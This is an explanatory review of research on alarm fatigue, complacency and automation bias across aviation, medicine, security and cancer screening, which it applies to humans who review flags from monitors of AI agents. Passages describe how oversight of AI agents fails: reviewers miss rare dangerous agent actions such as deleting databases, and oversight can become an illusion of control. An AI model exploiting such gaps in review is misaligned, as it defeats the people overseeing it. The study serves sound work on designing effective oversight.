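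Part of the improvement may come from the delay, because a conflict is easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. The second alert was also slightly more sensitive. Wickens and Colcombe said they couldn't fully explain a gain this large and warned against expecting it from systems with more false alarms. About 70% of their second alert's warnings were true, compared with 56% in the gauge experiment and far fewer in many real systems.

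Gérard and Manzey (2010), whose experiment Schuler describes, concluded that people react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. When the share of true alarms fell 20 percentage points, from 90% to 70%, participants followed alarms without checking about 25% less often. A fall of only 5 points, from 98% to 93%, in the share of silences that were safe had about the same effect on reliance. But the two changes were similar in relative terms. The chance that an alarm was false tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the chance that there was a problem during a silence rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%.

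Schuler's analysis of 22 studies found that people followed alarms more readily as more of them were true, with a slope of 0.74, and trusted silence more as it more often meant nothing was wrong, with a slope of 0.89. The difference between the slopes was not significant. People's checking may have been more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, but that comparison rested on very few studies.

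It seems unlikely that one false alarm generally harms a person's behaviour more than one miss does. In practice, though, false alarms cause most of the harm because they are much more common and the person seldom learns of the misses.

### Drug warnings, security alerts and tornadoes

Doctors have faced this imbalance since hospitals began to build drug-safety warnings into prescribing software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. An override may be correct, for example when a doctor knows that the patient has taken the two drugs in question together for years without trouble. The override rate alone does not distinguish such cases from those in which the warning should have changed the prescription.

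*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) investigates what drives the overrides. It analyses three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, covering drug warnings and reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and a further 10% less likely with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

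The clinicians seem to have reacted to how much was competing for their attention at the time and how little of it was new. If exposure alone had worn them down, they would have become steadily less responsive to newly introduced reminders, but they did not. This is somewhat encouraging for designers, because removing repeated reminders is easier than restoring a clinician's patience. The process also differs from the one in the alarm experiments, because a repeated reminder may be correct.

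Security analysts, who review alerts from software that looks for intrusions, face a similar mixture. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about the quality of these alerts. The practitioners complained of very high numbers of false alerts, but attributed most of them to what the researchers call benign triggers. In these cases the software correctly detects the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator doing routine maintenance. The researchers describe checking such alerts as tedious work that can lead to burnout and eventually to desensitisation. Interviews can't show how many real attacks analysts overlook as a result.

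Monitors of AI agents will raise many flags of this kind. An agent that deletes a directory has done something worth noticing, even if the user asked for it. To avoid raising this flag, the monitor would need information about what the user wanted, because better detection of deletions won't remove it.

Studies of public warnings disagree on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the share of false tornado warnings in a county in the southeastern United States did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents also had little idea what that share was, and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. But PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. The results may differ because participants in an experiment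 see each false alarm, while a county's residents may never learn that a warning elsewhere was false. If so, a person who reviews an AI monitor's flags all day is more like the experiment's participants.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers see their false alarms, and they are the main exception to the cry-wolf effect. Their radar system raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined recorded tracks around 495 of these alerts, expecting that controllers had learned to disregard them. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

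Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by the same researchers, reported that aircraft at these centres did not lose their required separation more often either. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the alerting rules needed no substantial change.

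Two years earlier, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) had given the Federal Aviation Administration the opposite advice, which was to make reducing unnecessary alerts a top priority. Across the 607 conflict alerts it examined, controllers did not respond to 62% of those in high-altitude airspace and 44% of those around airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. In 67% of the cases where controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert.

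The two studies disagree more about how to describe what controllers did than about what they did. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, because they counted any alert that gave the controller no new information. That includes an alert about a real conflict the controller has already dealt with, just as it would include a security alert triggered by maintenance the analyst already knows about. Wickens and colleagues provide better evidence on desensitisation because they looked for it in the controllers' own responses, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues inferred the danger from research in other fields.

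The study compared only centres with false-alert rates of 28% or higher, so it doesn't show how controllers would behave with hardly any false alerts. It also doesn't cover much worse systems. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace, suggests that controllers might come to disregard alerts where false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms.

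Several features of the job could explain why these controllers kept responding. They were already watching the aircraft, so they could check an alert against what they knew by glancing at the screen in front of them. They may also have known why particular alerts were false. Allendoerfer and colleagues transcribed a radio exchange in which a pilot asked why a properly flown approach kept setting off low-altitude warnings, a related type of alert. The controller explained that someone had programmed the warning grid with the wrong altitudes, so that on a normal descent "the thing starts going bananas". A controller who knows this can discount the warnings on that approach without discounting them elsewhere.

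Neither study tested these explanations against each other. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues support the second, since people ignored far fewer alarms once they could check them. One result from the radar study may bear on the first. When a conflict was harder to visualise, which also made it harder to judge whether an alert was right, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less.

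A developer who gets a flag about an agent's command has usually not been following the agent's work, and so starts with less information than the controller. Checking may still be quick if the flag includes the command, the reason for suspicion and enough context to judge both. A developer who gets only a warning, or gets the flag in the middle of other urgent work, is in a position more like that of the students who ignored alarms they could not check.

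## What happens to attention when the monitor is usually right?

In the coding-agent example, only 11 of the 98,912 actions the monitor left unflagged were dangerous. Someone who read unflagged actions for eight hours a day, at two minutes each, would come across a dangerous one about every seven or eight weeks. Probably no one would read as carefully in week six as on the first morning. In the early 1990s, psychologists used simulated flights to measure what happens to people in this position.

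### The 1993 flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, and the participants were supposed to catch those themselves.

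For some participants, the software detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse than the second at detecting the software's failures. The researchers described this as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

The constant condition included software that was constantly poor, so the experiment is mainly about the effect of stable reliability rather than high reliability. A likely explanation is that people form an impression of how much watching the software needs, and have no reason to revise it if nothing changes. When reliability keeps changing, no impression lasts long enough to become a habit. May and colleagues (1993) varied the level of reliability and found that people caught more failures when the automation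 was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the monitoring by hand.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to watch the systems. They detected failures very efficiently, whether the software's reliability was constant or changing. So the participants in the main experiment could have seen the failures, but missed them because looking at the system display meant looking away from the tracking and fuel tasks, which visibly got worse if neglected.

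A reviewer whose whole job is to read an AI agent's actions resembles the single-task participants, at least for the first half hour. A developer who starts three agents and goes back to writing a design document has competing work all day. If the monitor has behaved the same way for months, they seldom have a reason to check the agents when it flags nothing.

### Where attention goes

The eye-tracking study of drone pilots by Wickens and colleagues shows how this happens. Pilots with a perfect alarm seldom looked at the gauges and spent most of the time they saved searching for targets in the camera view. That view took 59% of their looking time, compared with 50% for pilots with no alarm. This was a sensible use of attention, because the researchers had told them that the alarm was perfectly reliable. Freeing attention in this way is one of the main reasons to install an alarm, and it does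 harm only if the alarm sometimes fails.

Looking more often does not fully protect against missed failures either. Pilots with a miss-prone alarm spent more time checking the gauges and less time searching for targets, but the extra checking did not help them detect more failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey gave the standard account of these results in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They connected complacency with automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own examination of the evidence. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people watching over automated processes, and automation bias in people taking advice from decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, and that automation bias also depends on where people direct their attention. Some researchers had treated it as an error of judgement, like the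 mental shortcuts people take when estimating probabilities. A pilot who doesn't look at the gauges because no alarm has sounded has stopped collecting information that could show the machine to be wrong, and so has a doctor who doesn't look at the test results because the software has named a disease.

They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. An organisation therefore can't assume that experienced reviewers will be immune, or that written instructions to stay vigilant will have much effect. These findings don't settle whether more specific training, such as letting people see the aid fail, works better.

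### Missing a problem and following bad advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) distinguished two errors that people make with an imperfect aid. An error of omission is failing to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a developer lets a dangerous command run because the monitor raised no alert. An error of commission is following the aid's advice although it is wrong, as when a developer cancels a harmless database migration because the monitor flagged it as destructive.

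A monitor for rare problems mostly leads people to miss problems (errors of omission), because they learn to trust it when it flags nothing and to doubt its flags. Acting on wrong information from an AI (errors of commission) is more of a danger when its positive statements are usually right, for example when it explains what caused a fault or says it has checked a piece of code.

The most detailed evidence on commission errors comes from several experiments with a simulated space capsule, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). The capsule's life-support system runs automatically until one of nine faults occurs in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. An alarm then comes on, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator can check the diagnosis against the system's readings, but most readings are hidden until clicked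 and then stay visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. Meanwhile, the operator has other work, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

The simulation records which readings a person checked before accepting a diagnosis, because each reading takes a click to open. In two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Participants who had never seen the aid make a mistake, for example in training, failed to check more often. Only a minority of participants who had opened every necessary reading still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

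So most errors of commission in these studies were failures to look, which supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view that the two phenomena share a cause. But some people did look. From their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues identified three ways in which a person can end up following wrong advice:

- The person checks some of the readings and stops before reaching the one that contradicts the aid.
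- The person sees the contradiction and decides that the aid is more likely to be right.
- The person opens the contradictory reading but doesn't take in what it means, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing".

A log of clicks can identify the first of these people but cannot distinguish between the other two, because both opened the right reading and followed the aid. The difference matters for design because someone who weighed the evidence and sided with the aid may need better information about when the aid fails, while someone who looked at the reading without taking it in already had the necessary information on the screen.

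Other work suggests that people often follow bad advice even when they can see evidence against it. In Sarter and Schroeder (2001), pilots responded to icing on a simulated aircraft, which calls for different actions depending on whether the ice is on the wings or the tail. Correct advice improved their decisions considerably. When the advice was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a similar result for AI predictions of whether a patient would have a medical emergency. Accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even though people could see data that did not support it.

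The evidence is mixed on whether having an aid do less limits the harm from relying on it too much. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Manzey and colleagues tested three versions of an aid with 56 engineering students. One version only diagnosed the fault, a second also listed the necessary actions, and a third carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three and did not depend on how much the aid did, although the researchers had expected more complacency with the more automated versions. Students did have more trouble going back to doing the job by hand after using the most automated version.

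In the capsule simulation, a diagnosis alone was enough to stop many people from checking. An approval prompt that only describes what an agent wants to do, without recommending an answer, may also discourage people from checking.

### Rare problems are hard to find without a monitor too

People miss rare things even when no machine is helping them, so a reviewer who misses a dangerous action while working with a reliable monitor is not necessarily complacent. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showed that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even though each target is just as visible as when targets are common. This is called the low-prevalence effect.

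Part of what happens follows from base rates. If nearly every case is harmless, a slightly suspicious case is still probably harmless, so a reasonable person demands more evidence before calling it a problem. That reduces false alarms, but the person also misses some real problems that don't look suspicious enough. The next table shows the results for an ideal reviewer who works without a monitor, distinguishes problems from harmless cases very well (d′ = 3), and tries to make as few mistakes as possible.

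| Share of cases that are problems | Problems missed | Harmless cases called problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 0.007% |

In every row, this reviewer is equally attentive and equally good at telling problems from harmless cases. Only the base rate differs, yet the share of problems missed rises from 7% to 79%. The reviewer misses so many because the calculation counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss did 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best policy at a base rate of 0.1% would be to accept more false alarms and miss only about 23% of the problems.

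Real people also get tired and bored, as the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited showed. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) go further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that perfect vigilance is impossible for humans, however much a job demands it.

To tell complacency from the low-prevalence effect, researchers therefore have to compare reviewers who have a monitor with reviewers who don't. Suppose reviewers with a monitor catch only 30% of the problems it misses. If reviewers without one also catch 30% of equally rare and equally difficult problems, the monitor has not made anyone less careful. If they catch 60%, it probably has. The problems need to be equally difficult because the ones a monitor misses may also be harder than average for people.

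If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer will probably miss many of the dangerous ones even without a monitor to distract them. A monitor that makes the reviewer somewhat less vigilant can therefore still improve overall detection, provided it catches more problems than the reviewer stops catching. May and colleagues found that people detect fewer failures when automation is also monitoring than when they monitor by hand. This shows that complacency is real, but the finding covers only failures the automation missed, so it does not mean that the person and the automation together detected less.

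### When not looking is the right decision

Moray and Inagaki (2000) raised a more basic objection to the research on complacency. Checking takes time and attention from other work, so a person with a very reliable system ought to check it only rarely. Even someone who follows this policy will sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure does not prove that the person was complacent.

The coding monitor shows how strong this argument is. About one in 9,000 unflagged actions is dangerous, so at two minutes an action, even a reviewer who recognized every dangerous action would need about 300 hours of reading to find each one. That is worth doing only if a dangerous action does more harm than 300 hours of work would cost, which is plainly not the case for an agent that edits a test website. If the monitor caught only half of the dangerous actions instead of 89%, finding each missed one would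 take about 66 hours, and far more checking would be worthwhile.

If an organisation decided to check a random 10% of the unflagged actions, its reviewers would on average see only about one of the 11 dangerous ones. An auditor who looked only at the outcome would find that human oversight had failed to stop about 90% of the problems the monitor missed. The auditor might blame the reviewers for not paying attention, even though they had done all the checks the organisation had decided to pay for.

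To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that people check the system less than they should. This requires measuring how often they check, separately from whether they catch the failure, and working out how often they should check, given the time and effort checking takes, the harm a missed failure would do and what they could know about the system's reliability. Defining complacency as checking "less than its real error rate warrants" already implies this standard, but many experiments do not measure it.

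The 1993 experiment does not show whether people checked too little, because it compared only how many failures they detected. People who checked sensibly would also have produced its main results. When monitoring is the only task, looking takes no time away from other work, so people should look all the time and catch nearly everything, as they did. And when a system keeps changing, it makes sense to look more often to find out what state it is in.

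*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard. It assigned costs to the ways people could divide their attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and calculated the best strategy. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than people with other automation, as the complacency account predicts. But their strategy became more efficient over time. If growing trust in the automation had made them complacent, their strategy should have become less efficient, so the paper concluded that complacency did not explain their poor performance.

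That is good evidence against one explanation of one set of results, though it depends on the costs used in the model. The finding that the best strategy doesn't depend on reliability can't hold everywhere. In the coding monitor example, a fall in the hit rate from 89% to 50% made each hour of checking more than four times as productive.

The capsule experiments come closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, because they record each check and there is a known set of readings that would verify each diagnosis. Even so, operators who didn't open all of those readings were not clearly making a mistake. If they ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red and they had to control the system by hand until a correct repair was finished. A repair took one minute. People with other tasks to do might reasonably have accepted that risk instead of checking every diagnosis from an aid that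 had always been right. Manzey and colleagues also found that people adapted to experience, and that seeing the aid fail changed their behaviour more than seeing it succeed. People learning how much checking is worthwhile would behave roughly this way, because one failure is more informative than another success when successes are common.

The objection does not apply to the people who opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. They had already done the checking, so ignoring what they found saved them no effort. They were a minority in the experiments, but they are the clearest evidence that an aid can impair judgement as well as reduce checking. The pilots who followed bad advice about icing, despite what they could feel the aircraft doing, may be another example.

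The reason reviewers rarely check matters in practice to the organisation that runs the monitor. If their time is worth more elsewhere, they will start checking more when the organisation gives them more time or makes checks quicker. If the system's long success has dulled their attention, extra time may not help much. A third possibility is that checking rarely makes sense for the reviewers but not for the organisation, because the reviewers do the work of every check while someone else bears the harm of a missed problem.

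### People who interfere with a good aid

People can also defer too little to a reliable system. Research on decision aids that outperform people often finds this, as Bartlett and McCarley did with their images of coloured dots. Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey addressed the problem in a 2025 IEEE journal paper, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on this paper to describe the usual pattern, in which a person does better with a more accurate aid than alone, but worse than the aid would have done by itself. In-Mind calls what people do in these cases *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it, and lists examples from baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews.

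In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a financial fraud detection task and an aid that highlighted important sources of information. They told one group that the aid was 100% reliable, one that it was 90% reliable and one that it was 80% reliable, and told a fourth group nothing about its reliability. Only the people who believed the aid was always right followed it systematically. In the other groups, people working with the aid scored below the aid's own reliability.

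In-Mind suggests several reasons. People underestimate how accurate the system is, even after seeing the statistics. They also dismiss advice from an AI that they would have accepted from a person, which fits McCarley's finding that people combine their judgements less efficiently with an aid's than with another person's. Finally, people who are responsible for a decision feel that they should contribute something to it, and simply agreeing with a machine feels wrong. This last reason is the most relevant to oversight, because a law or company policy requiring a person to review an AI's decisions gives that person a reason to find something to change.

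The same reviewer can show both complacency and interference. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts, 950 of them right, and a reviewer overturns 80. This corrects 20 errors but introduces 60 new ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 91%. An experimenter who looked only at the AI's 50 errors would see that the reviewer missed 30 and call this over-reliance, while one who looked only at the 950 correct verdicts would see 60 wrongly overturned and call it distrust. The reviewer has trouble telling which verdicts are wrong, so urging more trust or more suspicion would only trade one kind of error for the other.

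It gets harder for a reviewer to improve on an AI's verdicts as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a reviewer overturns only 2% of the correct verdicts. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the reviewer introduces 19 errors per 1,000 verdicts, and must correct at least 19 of the AI's 50 errors, or 38%, to avoid lowering accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer introduces about 20 errors and has only ten to correct, so accuracy falls even if the reviewer catches all ten.

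Accuracy is not always the right measure, though. If an uncorrected error does 50 times as much harm as a needless correction, the reviewer with the 99% accurate AI has to catch only one error in 1,000 verdicts to be worth having. Harm will often be this uneven in the oversight of AI agents, since stopping an agent for a few minutes usually does far less damage than letting it delete a production database. But in a hospital or a court, overturning a correct decision may be as harmful as accepting a wrong one.

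Gaube and colleagues include both problems in their framework, warning that overseers can miss an AI's errors and can also introduce errors and biases of their own. They consider the most serious case to be badly designed oversight that creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of decisions a day, nearly all of them correct, and has no good way to tell which few are wrong is in that position even if they never stop paying attention.

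## What happened when doctors were given AI flags?

When a monitor and a reviewer both miss a problem, usually nobody finds out. Cancer screening is an exception, because doctors diagnose many missed cancers within a year or two and registries record them. Radiologists have also worked with imperfect software for over a quarter of a century, since the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998. They use it to look for breast cancer, which screening finds in only about five of every 1,000 women.

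### Marks on a mammogram

The early software marked areas that looked suspicious, but the radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. In a British trial of one product, ImageChecker, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without it. On average, it neither helped nor harmed their performance. But the software missed only about 16 cancers in the trial, too few to show what readers do when it misses one.

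In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 of these readers examined 60 cases that included 30 cancers. The software had failed on 20 of the cancers, leaving nine unmarked and putting marks only in the wrong places on the other 11. The readers knew from the trial that the software was good at finding cancers, and nobody told them that this set was different. They recalled 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were difficult, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers without the software, who recalled 68% of the cancers.

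| Share of cases recalled | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women, with marks | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy women, no marks | 6% | 12% |

The researchers added the second group only after the first group's results surprised them, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The second group may have been more willing to recall women in general, since it recalled more in every row. But the gap was 9 percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones, which a general difference between the groups doesn't easily explain. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

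Readers with the software may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, which would be an error of omission caused by complacency. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some also noticed an abnormality but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Readers with the software recalled half as many of the healthy women with unmarked mammograms as readers without it, which fits this second explanation. For unmarked cases, d′ calculated from the group averages is 0.75 with the software and 1.07 without it. The software seems to have made readers more reluctant to recall women with unmarked mammograms and somewhat worse at telling which of them had cancer.

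Readers had some reason to be reassured when the software marked nothing. Suppose it marks 90% of cancers, as an early evaluation found, and 73% of healthy women's mammograms, as it did in this set. If five in 1,000 women have cancer, a mark raises a woman's chance of having it only from 1 in 200 to 1 in 162, while the absence of marks lowers it to 1 in 538. The absence of marks is therefore more informative than their presence, although the designers meant the marks to be informative. At about two marks per case, a reader would also see more than 400 false marks for every cancer the software marked.

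People may still trust the absence of marks too much. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found that radiologists took the software's false-alarm rate into account when its result was positive but not when it was negative, although the rate matters in both cases. If the software marked only 10% of healthy women's mammograms and still caught 90% of cancers, the absence of marks would lower a woman's chance of cancer to about 1 in 1,800. A radiologist who ignores the false-alarm rate would trust a negative result just as much if the software marked more healthy women's mammograms.

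In everyday practice, the marks seem to have had the opposite effect on American radiologists. Seven screening facilities began using ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. Their false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and they did 20% more biopsies. Their hit rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily have been chance, since only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. The facilities found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after. By the same formula, d′ was 2.15 before and 2.13 after, so radiologists recalled more women without getting any better at telling who had cancer. A comparison that included 36 facilities without the software, and adjusted for differences between patients and radiologists, found lower overall accuracy with it. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues reported that digital mammography was no more accurate with such software than without it.

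The theory of aided decisions suggests that even an ideal reader would have gained very little from knowing only which mammograms had marks. Software that marks 90% of cancers and 73% of healthy cases has a d′ of about 0.67. If it gave a graded score, it could raise a radiologist's d′ from 2.15 to about 2.25 at best. With a yes-or-no flag, the best combined d′ is estimated to be only slightly above 2.15. This estimate is rough because it treats a marked mammogram as a single flag and ignores where the marks are.

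Laboratory experiments have since looked for ways to keep the benefit of correct marks. According to the summary in *The message matters*, correct marks reduce misses, but when the software fails to mark a cancer, people miss it more often than they would with no software. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people who searched each image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw both at once, and raised no more false alarms. Alberdi's readers were also told to look at the films first, but they had the marks on paper from the start. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that simply telling people about the software's drawbacks made no difference, but a stronger warning with stronger instructions reduced over-reliance.

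### When the AI suggests a rating

Some later systems suggest a judgement about the whole mammogram instead of marking places to look. Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

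| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right and a lot when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists, though, gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 mammograms. Weighting the two columns accordingly gives about 71% correct ratings for the very experienced group and 62% for the inexperienced one, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion.

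The drop of up to 60 points compares ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with right ones. Right suggestions presumably improved some ratings, so the drop doesn't measure how much harm the AI did. Measuring that would require the same radiologists' ratings without any suggestion. A wrong rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because two ratings may lead to the same follow-up. And if a product were wrong for three mammograms in ten, radiologists would probably lose trust in it after a few weeks of real use, when they learned the outcomes.

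Experts may resist some kinds of bad advice better than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, and the AI sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with its false marks. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. The study had only three readers at each experience level, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune. But a mark gives the reader a specific place to check, and an expert can often see that the feature there is harmless, while a suggested rating may give them less to check.

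### The Swedish trial

The best evidence that AI can help doctors comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. In traditional screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women screened in 2021 and 2022 to either this double reading or reading supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious findings, as the older software did.

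*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The table combines the paper's results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

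| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In one trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than those without it, with 44% less scan reading and no more false alarms. The trial was designed to check that AI would not increase interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out an increase of more than 20% but does not establish a decrease.

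It is harder to tell whether finding the extra cancers helped women. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still have spared some women harsher treatment or saved their lives, but other women may have been treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, since cancers found early in one round should not turn up in the next.

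This went so much better than the older software because the AI was clearly more selective. The version used in MASAI gave its highest score, 10, to 87% of the cancers that screening had found when it was tested on Norwegian mammograms. It can't have given that score to many women in the Swedish trial, because using a single reader for everyone would have cut the reading by half, and the actual cut was 44%. A score of 10 therefore gave the radiologists a lot of information, while a mark from ImageChecker gave them almost none.

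MASAI also used the AI score differently, to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have a cancer that screening can find, and that the AI gives its highest score to 1,000 women, including 52 of the 60. About one in 19 of the women whose mammograms get two readers then has cancer, compared with about one in 1,100 of the rest. Second readers therefore see cancers fairly often, which should also reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. Every mammogram with a lower score still gets one human reader.

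The trial compared the whole package with ordinary double reading, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the sorting. It had no group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI, and none in which the AI sorted the mammograms without marking them. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, gives some evidence on this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists in that study read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This was better than conventional double reading, although the AI could not have guided anyone's first reading.

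An accurate AI can apparently help in quite different arrangements, so the extra detections more likely came from its accuracy than from the arrangement. The arrangement did save work, and it protected against the AI's misses because a radiologist still read the low-scoring scans. That protection mattered because, in the Norwegian data, the same version of the AI gave its highest score to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 55%. A developer who copies this arrangement for AI agents but leaves low-scoring actions unread loses the protection.

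### Detection after the AI is switched off

A doctor who does well with an AI may do worse when it is unavailable. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to report this in real patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

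The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to the AI became less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, possibly because they were waiting for it to point things out.

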